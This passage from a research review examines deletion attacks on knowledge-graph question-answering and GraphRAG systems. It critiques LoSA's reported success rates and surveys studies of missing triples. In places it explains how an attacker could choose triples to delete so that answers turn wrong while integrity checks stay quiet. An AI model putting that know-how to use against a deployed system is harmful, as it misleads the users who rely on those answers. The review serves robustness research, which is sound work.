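Pokharel and colleagues began with 486 questions and kept 208. They dropped 216 because the query or its answer was missing or invalid, and another 62 because the answer was a plain value, such as a date or a number, rather than an entity with its own node in the graph.

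They refer to the source only as "the QALD dataset". QALD is a long-running series of benchmarks, and the edition that fits best is *QALD-9-plus* (Perevalov, Usbeck and colleagues, 2022). It has 558 questions with DBpedia queries, and 507 of them also have Wikidata queries.

A benchmark can lose answers because the graph has changed. When Perevalov and colleagues reran the DBpedia queries on a newer version of the graph, the new answers overlapped with the old ones by 50% or less for 313 of the 558 questions. But LoSA's loss of 216 questions, or 44%, is still high. Srivastava and colleagues lost 25% of their test questions when they removed those without an answer in their copy of Wikidata. If MST5 wrote the queries for LoSA, its mistakes could account for some of the difference. The success rates would then apply only to questions that the system could already answer.

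Removing plain values also removed counting questions, on which a deletion should easily produce a wrong answer. Usbeck, Yan and colleagues found in *QALD-10* that 90 of the earlier benchmark's 558 DBpedia queries count something and another 41 ask for a yes or no. LoSA can't attack these questions because a number or a "yes" has no surrounding triples to collect, so the experiment doesn't test them.

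Pokharel and colleagues' single total of 208 for both graphs is also odd, because some questions have an answer in only one of them. For example, Perevalov and colleagues couldn't convert the question about the calories in a baguette because Wikidata didn't contain the information.

### Success at each budget

Pokharel and colleagues tested five budgets on each graph. These are the strict success rates:

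| Maximum deletions (*k*) | DBpedia | Wikidata |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 30.9% | 9.8% |
| 5 | 31.1% | 5.6% |
| 7 | 33.3% | 11.4% |
| 9 | 25.6% | 9.9% |
| 11 | 23.1% | 8.9% |

When they also counted empty answers as successes, the success rate rose to about 70% on DBpedia and 60% on Wikidata. They don't give the budget for these figures. If the figures are for the best budget, seven, about 37% of the DBpedia questions and 49% of the Wikidata questions ended up with no answer. In that case, more questions lost their answer than got a different one on both graphs.

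With 208 questions, the margin of error is about 6 percentage points either way for each DBpedia rate and about 4 for each Wikidata rate. A different set of similar questions might shift the rates by that much. The first three DBpedia rates are therefore too close to rank, as are most of the Wikidata rates. Going from three deletions to seven made little or no measurable difference on either graph.

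The rates also don't quite fit the number of questions. Only one of the ten rates in the table, 23.1%, corresponds to a whole number of the 208 questions (48). A rate of 33.3%, for example, would be 69.3 questions. Pokharel and colleagues also give the DBpedia peak as 33.7% in one place, which would be 70 questions. The number of questions may have varied between runs, in which case some of the differences between budgets could come from the choice of questions.

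The paper's pseudocode counts any answer that differs from the original as a success, including an empty one, but its text excludes empty answers. The success rates in the table must follow the text's definition, since the pseudocode's would have produced rates close to 70% and 60%.

### Why success falls after seven deletions

On DBpedia, the strict rate falls by about ten points, or roughly 21 questions, as the budget rises from seven to eleven deletions. Pokharel and colleagues suggest two reasons. One is "over-pruning", where the attack deletes so much that the query returns nothing, which they don't count as a success. The other is that larger budgets lead LoSA to delete irrelevant triples.

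The second reason doesn't work because deleting a triple that a query doesn't use doesn't change the result. LoSA deletes the first *k* triples in a list, so if the order stays the same, a budget of nine deletes the same triples as a budget of seven, plus two more. If the query doesn't use those two, the answer is the same with either budget.

Over-pruning is possible in principle, but LoSA can't cause it in the earlier example with three rivers. Deleting one length produced a wrong answer there, and deleting all three produced none. LoSA can't delete all three because every candidate triple has to include the original answer. It can delete the longest river's length and the triple that classifies it as a river, but nothing about the second-longest, which therefore remains the answer however large the budget is.

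The same is true of most questions with several answers. For example, the Rhône and the Saône both flow through Lyon. If LoSA targets the Rhône in the question "Which rivers flow through Lyon?", the Saône will stay in the results however many triples around the Rhône are deleted.

There are exceptions when a relation in the query links the answers to each other. For example, suppose the question is "Which Nobel laureates taught another laureate?" and Ana taught Ben, who taught Carla. The answers are Ana and Ben. If LoSA targets Ben, deleting the link from Ben to Carla leaves Ana as the only answer, and deleting the link from Ana to Ben as well leaves none. But such questions are unusual and unlikely to account for 21 out of 208.

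The fall therefore doesn't follow from the algorithm as written, though small departures from it could explain the result:

- **Collecting triples around every answer.** The algorithm names a single answer entity, but the program may have used all of them. A question with eight answers, each supported by one triple, would have five answers left after three deletions, one after seven and none after nine. Over-pruning would then be the right explanation.
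- **Not restoring the graph.** The pseudocode deletes triples and never puts them back. If the program ran through all the questions this way, attacks on early questions could have removed the evidence for later ones. The total could reach 2,288 deletions at a budget of eleven, compared with 624 at a budget of three.
- **Choosing different triples in each run.** The text describes a random choice of *k* triples when there are many candidates, while the pseudocode takes the first *k*. A database can also return the same triples in a different order each time. The results could then move up or down between budgets by chance.

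The last of these might also explain the Wikidata results, which drop from 9.8% to 5.6% and then rise to 11.4%. Counting the empty answers at each budget would help separate the explanations. If over-pruning is responsible, the number of empty answers should rise as the number of wrong answers falls. Pokharel and colleagues report mostly empty answers beyond a budget of seven but don't give the counts.

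### Why complex questions look weaker

According to Pokharel and colleagues, most of the successful attacks were on complex questions. They list questions with superlatives such as "longest" or "oldest", questions with several conditions, and questions about indirect relationships such as family ties. They conclude that the system is poor at reasoning and stores its facts "in isolation".

This misdescribes MST5, because the facts come from the database, not the model. If the length of the longest river is missing and the database returns the second-longest, the query has worked correctly on incomplete data. A person who reasoned perfectly from the same graph would give the same answer.

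The pattern also follows partly from the definition of success. When the attack removes the only answer to a simple lookup question, the query returns nothing. Strict success doesn't count empty answers, so the question appears robust. Pokharel and colleagues don't break down the empty answers by type of question, so readers can't tell whether simple questions survived the attack or just stopped producing answers.

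Superlatives, on the other hand, should produce wrong answers, and they did, but there are probably too few of them to explain the DBpedia results. Usbeck and colleagues found that 47 of the 558 DBpedia queries in the earlier benchmark sort their results, which is how a query usually finds the longest or oldest of something. At the same proportion, LoSA's 208 questions would include about 18 superlatives, but around 69 attacks succeeded at the best budget. Even if the 208 included all 47 and every attack on them worked, at least 20 successes would still need another explanation.

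For Wikidata, superlative questions could account for nearly all of the attack's successes. Of the 507 queries, 55 sort their results, and the same proportion would give about 23 superlatives among 208 questions. The best budget produced about 24 successes. The match may be a coincidence, since the source of the questions is uncertain and the filtering could have changed the proportion of superlatives.

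Many of the remaining successes on DBpedia may come from questions with more than one correct answer. Suppose a question asks for films by a certain director with a certain actor, and there are five. If the attack removes one, the system returns the other four, which counts as a strict success even though all four are correct. This depends on the number of answers rather than the number of conditions, so it would also happen with the simpler question "Which films did this person direct?"

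Even the radium question can work this way, because Marie Curie had two daughters. If the graph lists both, deleting the triple for Irène leaves only Ève, so the user receives an incomplete answer but not a false one. Strict success therefore combines two different harms. Reporting separate rates for questions with one answer and questions with several would show how common each harm is.

Pokharel and colleagues also argue that multi-hop questions are fragile because an attacker can break the chain at any link. This is true, but LoSA deletes only triples that touch the answer, so it doesn't test breaks farther from the answer.

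### DBpedia and Wikidata compared

Strict success at the best budget was about three times as high on DBpedia as on Wikidata. Pokharel and colleagues conclude that using Wikidata makes a KGQA system "inherently robust". The loose rates, 70% and 60%, don't support this. The difference is only ten points, with a margin of error of about nine points if we treat the two results as independent samples.

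Deletions therefore changed the answer almost as often on Wikidata as on DBpedia, but about four in five of the changed answers on Wikidata were empty, compared with just over half on DBpedia. A user of the Wikidata system would be less likely to see a wrong answer but more likely to see none.

Pokharel and colleagues offer several explanations for the difference, but they don't test any of them:

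**Redundancy.** According to the LoSA paper, Wikidata has more redundant structure. If that redundancy helped preserve the original answer, it should lower the loose rate, but the rate is only slightly lower. Wikidata stores many facts in two forms, but a query normally reads only one of them, and LoSA targets that form.

Wikidata lists many names for each entity, which can help a system recognise what a question refers to. MST5 recognises entities with a separate tool, so the names in the attacked graph shouldn't make any difference.

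**More complex queries.** They argue that Wikidata's complex queries often preserve the answer. Some Wikidata queries are more complex than their DBpedia equivalents. Perevalov and colleagues note that asking when Finland joined the EU takes one triple pattern in DBpedia and three in Wikidata. But the Wikidata queries in their benchmark are simpler on average. Usbeck and colleagues found that these have a mean of 1.64 triple patterns in the test set and 1.69 in the training set, compared with 1.99 and 1.73 for DBpedia. In any case, extra patterns that must all match should make a query easier to break, because each one depends on another triple.

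Pokharel and colleagues describe DBpedia as the sparser graph in their results section, but in their conclusion they say that Wikidata is robust because it is "sparse and well-connected". The sizes they report work out to about 200 triples per entity for DBpedia and 150 for Wikidata. These figures don't establish which graph is sparser, because the DBpedia entity count covers only the English edition and Wikidata often uses several triples for one fact.

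A simpler explanation may be that DBpedia queries more often return several answers. Usbeck and colleagues point out that a Wikidata query for a country's head of state will usually return only the current one because of Wikidata's ranks. DBpedia doesn't rank its triples this way, so the same query could also return former heads of state. Removing one of these answers would count as a strict success.

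The benchmark offers some indirect support for this. Usbeck and colleagues found that 46 of the 558 DBpedia queries accept alternative patterns, compared with 16 of the 507 Wikidata queries. An alternative pattern gives the query another place to find an answer after a deletion. If this explanation is right, the gap reflects how many answers each query started with, and DBpedia isn't necessarily more fragile than Wikidata.

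The Wikidata result might also be different on the live site, since LoSA deleted triples from a private copy. There, lower-ranked values could have replaced some of the deleted ones, as in the Versailles example. Some questions that returned nothing in the experiment might then have returned a wrong answer.

### Effects on other questions and on the graph

Pokharel and colleagues used GERBIL-QA, an online platform for scoring KGQA systems, to check whether the attack changes other answers. They report an F1 of 0.985 with three deletions, 0.981 with five and 0.978 with seven, and conclude that the attack causes very little collateral damage.

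These figures probably compare the system's answers after the attack with its answers before it. They can't be ordinary accuracy scores, because MST5 gets only about half that on standard benchmarks. If the comparison covered 208 questions, a score of 0.978 would be equivalent to losing about four and a half answers completely. That would be a large loss from attacking one question but a small one from attacking many. Pokharel and colleagues don't say how many questions they had attacked when they measured this, or whether the score included those questions.

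GERBIL's treatment of empty answers could also affect the result. Usbeck and colleagues explain that a system gets full marks for returning nothing when the reference answer is also empty. If Pokharel and colleagues recomputed the reference answers on the altered graph, a question that lost its answer would have counted as correct.

A few hundred benchmark questions can't reveal much of the damage. When LoSA attacks the question about the capital of France, it may also delete the triple recording Paris as the capital of the Île-de-France region. That deletion would go unnoticed unless the benchmark included a question about the region. An attacker who deleted only the triples in the match would avoid this side effect.

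Pokharel and colleagues also checked whether the attack changed the overall structure of the graph. With seven deletions, they measured three kinds of *centrality*, which are ways of scoring how important a node is:

| Measure | What it scores | Approximate change |
|---|---|---|
| PageRank | How many links a node has from other important nodes | 0.002 |
| Betweenness | How often a node lies on the shortest path between two others | 0.0003 |
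| Eigenvector centrality | How strongly a node is connected to other well-connected nodes | 0.0530 |

These numbers are hard to interpret without knowing which nodes they cover and how they are scaled. PageRank scores usually sum to 1 across the graph. With DBpedia's 6.6 million entities, the average score would be about 0.00000015, and a change of 0.002 would be roughly 13,000 times that. The reported figures are therefore more likely to be relative changes or to come from a small part of the graph.

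Pokharel and colleagues take the small changes as a sign that the attack could evade standard integrity checks. But deleting any seven triples from a graph of 1.3 billion would barely change centrality, whether or not the deletions removed the answer to a question. An operator would be much more likely to find the missing triples by comparing the store with a clean copy or by searching for countries that have no capital. The experiment didn't include either check.

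## Experiments that remove evidence without an attacker

LoSA targeted a system that runs queries. For systems built on graph neural networks or language models, much of the evidence about the effect of deleting triples comes from research on incomplete knowledge graphs. Real graphs lack many facts, so researchers test how well question-answering systems cope with the gaps. They take questions that a graph can answer, delete some of the supporting triples, much as an attacker would, and ask the questions again. They know which triples they deleted and change nothing else, so they can attribute a change in the answers to the deletions.

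### Which missing triples matter most

In MissDiag, Wang and colleagues compared four ways of removing evidence. They used 1,050 questions from the KGQAGen-10k benchmark, which supplies a small graph of evidence with each question. Thirteen systems answered every question with all of its evidence, and then again after each kind of removal:

- Random removal can delete any triple in the evidence graph.
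- Source-context removal deletes triples that touch an entity named in the question, but never one that touches the correct answer.
- Relation-level removal deletes triples with the most common relation in the evidence graph, then moves on to the next most common.
- Answer-adjacent removal deletes triples that touch the answer, then triples one step away from it.

The main experiment used a severity of 0.3, so an evidence graph of ten triples lost three.

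For the question "Which country does Ana work in?", the evidence leads from Ana to her employer, then to Lyon, then to France. Answer-adjacent removal would start with (Lyon, country, France). Source-context removal might delete the triple linking Ana to her employer, or an irrelevant triple, such as the one giving her birthplace.

The table gives the range of results for each type of system. A negative loss means that the system did better with less evidence.

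| Type of system | F1 with all evidence | Loss: random | Loss: source-context | Loss: relation-level | Loss: answer-adjacent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained graph networks (3) | 46.7 to 80.8 | 1.9 to 4.5 | −24.1 to −1.2 | −5.2 to 2.7 | 11.9 to 12.2 |
| Graph prompting methods (3) | 45.7 to 52.9 | 7.0 to 10.1 | −0.7 to 4.2 | 5.3 to 11.2 | 10.3 to 13.8 |
| Language models that explore the graph in steps (3) | 79.5 to 81.7 | 6.8 to 12.1 | 2.3 to 3.9 | 5.8 to 8.9 | 11.4 to 19.8 |
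| Language models given the triples as text (4) | 81.2 to 90.0 | 5.4 to 11.1 | −0.5 to 3.0 | 3.8 to 7.4 | 13.3 to 21.3 |

Answer-adjacent removal did the most damage to all thirteen systems. With the same budget, it lowered scores by between 1.3 and 6.4 times as many points as random removal. Even crude targeting therefore helps an attacker. The removal rule resembles LoSA's choice of triples around the answer, but it ignores which relations the question needs.

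Randomly deleting 30% of the evidence lowered the worst-affected system's score by 22%, and ten of the thirteen systems lost less than 15%. If every answer had depended on one particular triple and the systems had no other way to find it, scores would have fallen by about 30%. Many answers must have had other support in the graph, or the systems guessed them or had already learned them.

Source-context removal helped several systems. The score of NSM, one of the trained graph networks, rose from 46.7 to 70.8. Wang and colleagues suggest that some of the evidence around the question's entity distracts the system, which makes sense for a network that must choose among everything reachable from that entity. But an operator couldn't use this rule to clean up a graph, because applying it requires knowing the answer. The rule also never deletes the triple that answers a one-hop question, since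 that triple connects the question's entity to the answer.

Deleting triples around the question's entity does much more harm when those leading to the answer are not spared. Wang, Wang and Yu (2026), in *Topology-Aware Reasoning over Incomplete Knowledge Graph with Graph-Based Soft Prompting*, introduced GraSP, a system in which a graph neural network summarises the evidence for a language model. They deleted between 5% and 25% of the triples attached to the question's main entity, whether or not those triples led to the answer. On ComplexWebQuestions (CWQ), a set of multi-hop questions over Freebase, GraSP lost 10.8 points and three competing systems lost between 14.9 and 18.2. These systems also had to search outward from that entity, whereas those tested in MissDiag were given the evidence. An attacker can therefore do damage at either end of the chain between the question's entity and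 the answer, provided the deleted triples are on that chain.

The pattern in MissDiag held under other settings. Wang and colleagues tried severities of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5 on two language models, and answer-adjacent removal did the most harm each time. Its effect grew quickly with severity, but the effect of source-context removal barely changed. Accepting answers with the same meaning but different wording changed the losses by no more than one point.

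### Questions with several answers and little evidence

Wang and colleagues also divided the questions into groups and averaged the results for the four language models that received triples as text.

| Group | Questions | F1 with all evidence | Loss: random | Loss: answer-adjacent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | 888 | 90.8 | 6.8 | 14.4 |
| Several answers | 163 | 54.5 | 10.4 | 30.2 |
| Small evidence graph | 353 | 80.5 | 12.6 | 26.7 |
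| Medium evidence graph | 527 | 87.0 | 5.2 | 13.3 |
| Large evidence graph | 171 | 89.2 | 2.9 | 7.4 |

Questions with several answers lost more than half of their score under answer-adjacent removal, compared with about a sixth for questions with one answer. If a question asks for all the films by a director, each film has its own triple, so three deletions can remove three correct answers. If a question has only one answer, all three deletions may remove triples around that entity and still leave another triple that mentions it. The models also scored much lower on questions with several answers before any triples were removed, so they may have had less outside knowledge to make up for the missing triples.

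Small evidence graphs have fewer alternative routes to the answer. If two triples support an answer and the budget is one deletion, the attacker can remove half of the support. A large graph may mention the answer so many times that even a budget of 30% doesn't cover every useful triple. If obscure entities have fewer triples than famous ones, an attacker who wants to break the most answers with few deletions should therefore target the obscure ones.

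On single-answer questions, the models kept about 84% of their score after losing the evidence closest to the answer. The main comparison in MissDiag has no condition in which the models receive no triples, so it can't distinguish answers supported by the remaining evidence from answers the models remembered.

### Deleting triples that the correct query uses

Other benchmarks delete triples on the route from the question to the answer. Xu, He and colleagues (2024) introduced the usual method in *Generate-on-Graph*. They used two Freebase question sets, CWQ and the simpler WebQSP, which include a correct SPARQL query for each question. They ran each query, collected the matching triples, excluded those containing plain values such as heights, and deleted each of the rest with a fixed probability. They also deleted any other relation between the same two entities, so that a system couldn't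 use a near-synonym. *When Correct Edges Cannot Be Verified* (2026) still follows this procedure.

At a probability of 40%, this removed an average of 4.3 connections per question from CWQ and 13.9 from WebQSP. *KG-Guard* (2026), a paper on detecting invented answers, notes that WebQSP questions tend to have more correct answers, which is probably why its average is higher.

Xu and colleagues measured how often a system's top answer was correct:

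| System | CWQ: full graph | CWQ: 40% deleted | WebQSP: full graph | WebQSP: 40% deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatKBQA, which writes queries | 76.5% | 39.3% | 78.1% | 49.5% |
| RoG, trained to plan paths through the graph | 66.1% | 54.2% | 88.6% | 78.2% |
| StructGPT, using GPT-3.5 | – | – | 76.4% | 60.1% |
| Think-on-Graph (ToG), using GPT-3.5 | 47.2% | 37.9% | 76.9% | 63.4% |
| Generate-on-Graph (GoG), using GPT-3.5 | 55.7% | 44.3% | 78.7% | 66.6% |

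Given only the question, GPT-3.5 was right 37.6% of the time on CWQ and 63.3% on WebQSP.

ChatKBQA lost 37% of its correct answers on WebQSP, where most questions take one hop, and 49% on CWQ. These losses are close to what the theory of monotone queries would suggest. If each triple has a 40% chance of deletion, a query that depends on one triple should fail 40% of the time, and a query that depends on a chain of two should fail 64% of the time, because both triples have to survive. These rates would be lower for queries with several matches or several correct answers.

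StructGPT, which lets a language model read the graph through a fixed set of functions, scored lower than the same language model with no graph. Xu and colleagues report the same for ToG, which uses a language model to explore the graph path by path, but their figures for it are less clear. On CWQ, ToG scored slightly above the plain prompt and slightly below a prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning (38.8%). On WebQSP, they give ToG's score as 63.4% in one table and 61.4% in another, and only the lower figure is below the plain prompt.

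The result is clearer with 80% of the relevant triples deleted. StructGPT fell to 43.7% on WebQSP, almost 20 points below the plain prompt, and ToG fell to 31.4% on CWQ. This shows that using a damaged graph can give worse results than using no graph. Xu and colleagues found that about 70% of ToG's correct answers came directly from the paths it explored, and less than 10% came from combining those paths with the model's own knowledge. When the right path was missing, ToG often failed to use what the model knew.

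They designed GoG to fix this. When it can't find a fact in the graph, it prompts the language model to write the missing triple. This helped, but with 80% of the triples deleted, GoG also scored below the plain prompt on both sets of questions.

Replacing the language model with a newer one has not clearly made these methods more robust. With GPT-4, ToG scored 56.1% on CWQ and 71.8% on WebQSP after 40% deletion. Wang, Wang and Yu reran it with GPT-5.2 in 2026 and got 59.2% and 70.2%. The two tests may have used different questions, so these small differences mean little. GraSP did better, at 68.6% and 83.9%, but these scores were about 14 and 10 points below its results on complete graphs.

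### One triple against a fifth of the graph

Most of these experiments delete far more evidence per question than an attacker trying to avoid notice would want to. Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Knowledge Graph Based Retrieval Augmented Generation Methods under Knowledge Incompleteness*, came closer to an attack limited to deleting one triple. For each question, they found the shortest paths from the question's entity to the answer, picked one path at random, and deleted one random triple from it. They compared this with random deletion from the whole graph and with giving the language model no graph evidence.

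These are the results on WebQSP, where accuracy is the average share of correct answers that appear in the system's response:

| System | Full graph | 20% of triples deleted at random | One triple on a path deleted | No graph evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoG | 76.8% | 72.2% | 65.4% | 50.5% |
| ToG | 44.2% | 41.6% | 38.3% | 34.6% |
| G-Retriever | 53.4% | 50.9% | 49.4% | 29.7% |

Deleting one triple on a path hurt performance more than deleting a fifth of the graph. This also held for all three systems on CWQ, although the difference was less than 0.3 points for two of them. Zhou and colleagues give Freebase's size as 126 million triples, so a fifth of it would be about 25 million.

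The last column shows each loss as a share of the accuracy gained from graph evidence. Graph evidence raised RoG's accuracy by 26.3 points, and deleting one triple removed 11.3 of them, or 43%. The share was 62% for ToG but only 17% for G-Retriever, which retrieves evidence worded similarly to the question and so depends less on an unbroken path.

A real attacker could do better with the same budget, because Zhou and colleagues chose both the path and the triple at random. When Ana's three employers are all in Lyon, a random choice has only a one in three chance of deleting the triple that all three paths share, whereas an attacker who looked for that triple would delete it every time.

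The experiments in this section delete triples at random or by a fixed rule, without trying alternatives and keeping the most harmful. Their results don't show the most damage an attacker could do with a given number of deletions, and losses at 30% or 40% removal don't show how much damage a smaller, better-chosen deletion would do. In MissDiag, the systems also couldn't look beyond the evidence supplied with the question, whereas a deployed system might find another route to the answer elsewhere in the graph.

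### When another route remains

A system may reasonably fail if nothing left in the graph supports the answer. To rule this out, Zhou, Zhu and colleagues built BRINK, a benchmark in which the direct triple is missing but other triples imply the answer. They describe it in *What Breaks Knowledge Graph based RAG?* (2025), which they presented at the EACL conference in March 2026.

The researchers first used software to find general rules in three graphs. One rule might be that if X has parent Z, and Z has child Y, then X and Y are siblings. They then deleted triples that could be inferred from such a rule, kept the triples needed for the inference, and had GPT-4 write a question about each deleted fact. For the question "Who is the brother of Justin Bieber?", the graph would no longer contain the triple linking him to Jaxon Bieber as a brother, but it would still list both as children of Jeremy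 Bieber.

They also replaced entity names with random numbers so that a language model couldn't answer from memory. All six systems in the main comparison became much less likely to find the answer whose triple was missing, even on a graph of simple family relationships.

Zhou and colleagues tested GoG separately and give exact figures for it. Multiplying two of their measures gives the share of questions for which GoG named the missing answer. That share fell from about 58% to 16% on the family graph, and from 26% to 5% on a graph drawn from Freebase. On the family graph, the share of questions with at least one correct answer fell only from 60% to 58%, because many questions had other correct answers. An operator who checked only for at least one correct answer would have missed most of the damage.

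The systems failed mainly at finding the evidence. Zhou and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o answered correctly 84% to 94% of the time when given the remaining path and the rule that connects it to the answer. In about 70% of the failures they analysed, the system hadn't retrieved a path that supported the answer, and in the rest it had retrieved one but still answered wrongly.

Redundancy in a graph therefore protects an answer only if the system can use it. Resilience, as database theory defines it, is a poor guide to these systems in one respect, because two independent routes to an answer may survive in the graph while the system follows neither. However, the benchmark is somewhat harsh. It includes rules that hold in as few as 30% of the cases where their conditions are met, and a cautious system might reasonably not draw some of those conclusions.

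Performance dropped less for systems trained on the benchmark than for those that relied on prompts. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the trained systems had learned to follow indirect routes because they were trained on graphs with missing triples. An attacker who deletes triples after training does not give a system this practice.

### Silence, wrong answers and memory

After a deletion, a system may give no answer, give a wrong one, or still answer correctly because its language model learned the fact in training.

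#### No answer

*Do I have the Knowledge to Answer?* (2022) introduced GrailQAbility, a benchmark that tests whether a system recognises that it can't answer a question. It was built by deleting entity types, relations, entities and facts from Freebase until 33% of the questions had no answer. Each kind of deletion accounts for about a quarter of these unanswerable questions.

The correct response depends on what is missing. If the graph has no relation for capitals, no valid query can express "What is the capital of France?", and the system should report no knowledge of the subject. If the relation exists but the triple for France doesn't, the system should write the usual query and report no answer. *RetinaQA* (2024) and *Iterative Repair with Weak Verifiers for Few-shot Transfer in KBQA with Unanswerability* (2024) use these two labels. An attacker who deletes a few triples will nearly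 always create the second case, because the relation still exists for other countries.

A system that did perfectly on this test would still lose the answer, but it wouldn't replace it with a false one.

The test also misses deletions that make the correct query return a wrong answer. It counts a question as answerable if the query returns anything, even the second-longest river when the longest is missing. Learning to recognise an empty result wouldn't protect a system from such a deletion.

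Many systems built on language models try to avoid leaving a question unanswered. If GoG's language model responds that the answer is unknown, the software searches one hop further. *Plan Then Retrieve* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that searches the web when the graph has no answer, and uses the model's own knowledge if it runs out of steps. GraSP also uses the model's knowledge when it reaches its limit. These designs can recover an answer, but they also give the system more chances to produce a wrong one.

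#### A wrong answer

In one case from their study of single deletions, Zhou and colleagues asked three systems "which country was Justin Bieber born in?" after deleting the triple that gave his nationality as Canadian. The graph still recorded that he was born in London, Ontario, and that London was in Canada, but none of the systems answered "Canada". G-Retriever answered "Ontario" and RoG answered "London".

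A fixed lookup query with one answer would have returned nothing, but a language model reads whatever triples the retrieval step finds, so a related fact can take the place of the missing one.

The replacement answer isn't always close to the correct one. One BRINK question asked for the source of an estimate of the number of mortgages in New York City. The correct answer was a government department, but the system answered "Pace University" after retrieving an irrelevant path about phone numbers. This error is easy to notice, but one like "London" might not be.

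These are individual examples, and neither paper by Zhou and colleagues reports how often a deletion led to a wrong answer rather than no answer. *KG-Guard* offers partial evidence from ordinary retrieval, without deliberate deletions. Even when the retrieved subgraph contained the correct answer, between 38% and 47% of the language model's answers were wrong, and it declined to answer only 1% to 11% of the time. Some of the wrong answers after a deletion would therefore probably have been wrong without it.

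#### A correct answer from memory

Xu and colleagues also ran GoG with no graph, which shows how much the language models already knew. With GPT-4 on WebQSP, it scored 84.4% with the full graph, 80.3% with 40% of the relevant triples deleted, and 75.7% with no graph. With Llama 3 on CWQ, the three scores were 59.6%, 54.6% and 54.0%. In the second case, the deletion lowered the score by only five points, but that was nearly all of the benefit of having a graph.

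BRINK also suggests that the models recognised the names of entities and recalled facts about them. Systems did considerably better when Zhou and colleagues used entities' real names instead of random numbers. Freebase's own identifiers, codes such as "/m/02mjmr" for Barack Obama, helped no more than random numbers.

How well a model's memory can replace missing evidence depends on the subject. In *Controlled Evaluation of Graph and Multimodal Augmentation in RAG*, Jonah, Akinseloyin and colleagues (2026) measured accuracy on document questions when the retrieved text lacked some of the necessary evidence. Across four language models, 58% of answers were correct on a set of questions about scientific papers, 35% on a set of multi-step general questions and none on a third set. Some of the correct answers may have come from the remaining evidence, so these figures are an upper limit on what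 memory contributed.

A language model's memory therefore helps most when the deleted triples are well-known facts. It would offer little protection for a company's private graph, because the model is unlikely to have learned those facts in training. Benchmarks based on Freebase may make systems that rely on this memory look safer than they are.

### Deleting nearly the whole graph

In *Learning to Deceive Knowledge Graph Augmented Models via Targeted Perturbation*, Raman, Chan and colleagues (2020) report a result that seems to contradict the others. They deleted all but ten triples from ConceptNet, a graph of everyday knowledge, and accuracy barely fell in one of their two tests.

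They used two models, RN and MHGRN. Each combines a language model, which processes the question, with a network that processes the graph. They trained both models on the full graph and didn't retrain them after the deletion.

| Model | OpenBookQA | CommonsenseQA |
|---|---|---|
| Language model without a graph | 62.0% | 53.4% |
| RN, full graph | 66.8% | 56.9% |
| RN, ten triples left | 66.8% | 52.2% |
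| MHGRN, full graph | 68.0% | 57.2% |
| MHGRN, ten triples left | 67.6% | 51.0% |

Deleting the graph lowered both models' accuracy on CommonsenseQA by more than the graph had raised it. On OpenBookQA, the graph appears to have improved accuracy by about five points, yet deleting it made almost no difference, so the models can't have been relying on its triples when they answered.

The improvement must have come from somewhere else. When Raman and colleagues replaced the graph network's entire output with zeros, the models still scored 64.8% and 66.4% on OpenBookQA. Training alongside a graph may therefore have improved the part of the model that reads the question. Deleting triples also leaves the entities in place, so the graph network may still have used what it had learned about them.

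The same test is useful for checking any claim of robustness. A system that keeps its accuracy after a deletion may have found other evidence, or it may never have used the graph much. Comparing it with a version that has no graph helps to tell which, but the OpenBookQA results show that this comparison can mislead if the two versions were trained differently.

Both tests are also multiple-choice, so answering them is very different from looking up a fact. OpenBookQA gives four options per question and CommonsenseQA gives five, so guessing would get 25% or 20% right. The model only has to judge which option fits best, and a language model can often do that from the wording. Deleting a triple doesn't remove the correct option from the list, and the model must still pick an option.

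A KGQA system has to find Paris among millions of entities rather than pick it from a list of options, and if the triple that leads there is missing, Paris may never become a candidate. OpenBookQA's result therefore gives little reason to expect that a system which looks up its answers would still answer correctly after losing its evidence.

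## Deleting connecting facts from graphs that feed language models

A GraphRAG system builds its graph from documents and uses it mainly to help choose which passages to give a language model. Deleting a triple leaves the fact in the source text, so the deletion does harm only if it keeps a needed passage from reaching the model.

### How the graph finds passages

Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge Graph-Guided Retrieval Augmented Generation*, describe the pipeline that Tang and colleagues later attacked. Before any question arrives, the software splits the documents into passages and has a language model extract triples from each one. Every triple keeps a link to its passage. The system then handles a question in five steps:

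1. It finds the ten passages whose meaning is most similar to the question.
2. It collects the triples from those passages, which form a small graph.
3. It follows connections one hop outward and adds the passages that the newly reached triples came from.
4. It drops redundant connections, ranks the rest by relevance and keeps at most ten passages.
5. A language model reads these passages and answers.

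Take the question "What post did the star of *A Kiss for Corliss* hold in the US government?" Suppose an article about the film says it stars Shirley Temple, and Temple's biography says she served as Chief of Protocol. The question resembles the film article but has little in common with the biography. The triple (A Kiss for Corliss, cast member, Shirley Temple) leads the system from the film to Temple, and a triple about her career then leads it to the biography.

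If an attacker deletes the cast triple, the film article still names Temple, but the system may have no route from there to the biography. In that case, the language model can tell who the star was but not what post she held, unless it learned the fact in training or the biography was already among the ten most similar passages.

On HotpotQA, a set of multi-hop questions about Wikipedia articles, Zhu and colleagues measured an answer F1 of 0.663 with the outward step and 0.626 without it. The gap widened from about four points to seven when they swapped the names of entities so that the model couldn't answer from memory. An attack that only blocks this step is therefore unlikely to lower F1 by much more than that. Questions that join distant passages are most at risk, because *When to use Graphs in RAG* (2025) found that ordinary passage search does well on simple facts without a graph.

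### Bridge triples and the deletion budget

Tang and colleagues start from the central entities of the documents, such as the subject of an article. A triple is a bridge triple if both its ends are central entities. The cast triple qualifies if the film and Temple each have an article. The triple (Shirley Temple, served as, Chief of Protocol) qualifies only if the post has an article too.

This definition depends only on the two ends of a triple, not on whether the question needs the connection or whether the documents are connected in some other way. For example, the film and Temple might both have a triple leading to "America", so deleting the cast triple wouldn't fully separate them. Bridge deletion is therefore a rule of thumb, not a minimum cut. Its advantage over the answer-adjacent removal that Wang and colleagues tested is that the attacker doesn't need to know the answer.

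With the budget of 5%, rounded down, the attack deletes two triples from an evidence graph of 40 and none from a graph of 19. It picks bridge triples at random, and deletes other triples as well if there aren't enough bridges to use up the budget.

The attack probably deleted very few triples. Zhu and colleagues extracted 211,356 triples from 66,581 HotpotQA documents, or about three per document. Tang and colleagues used a version of HotpotQA that supplies ten documents with each question. If their graphs were similar, a typical one would have had at most about 32 triples, and the attack would have deleted one of them.

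The attacker must be an insider or have compromised the component that handles the graph. Park, Le and Cooper (2026) also assume an insider with write access in *Hop-Decayed Influence*, and they point out that common GraphRAG systems store parts of their index without separate integrity checks.

### What deletion does on its own

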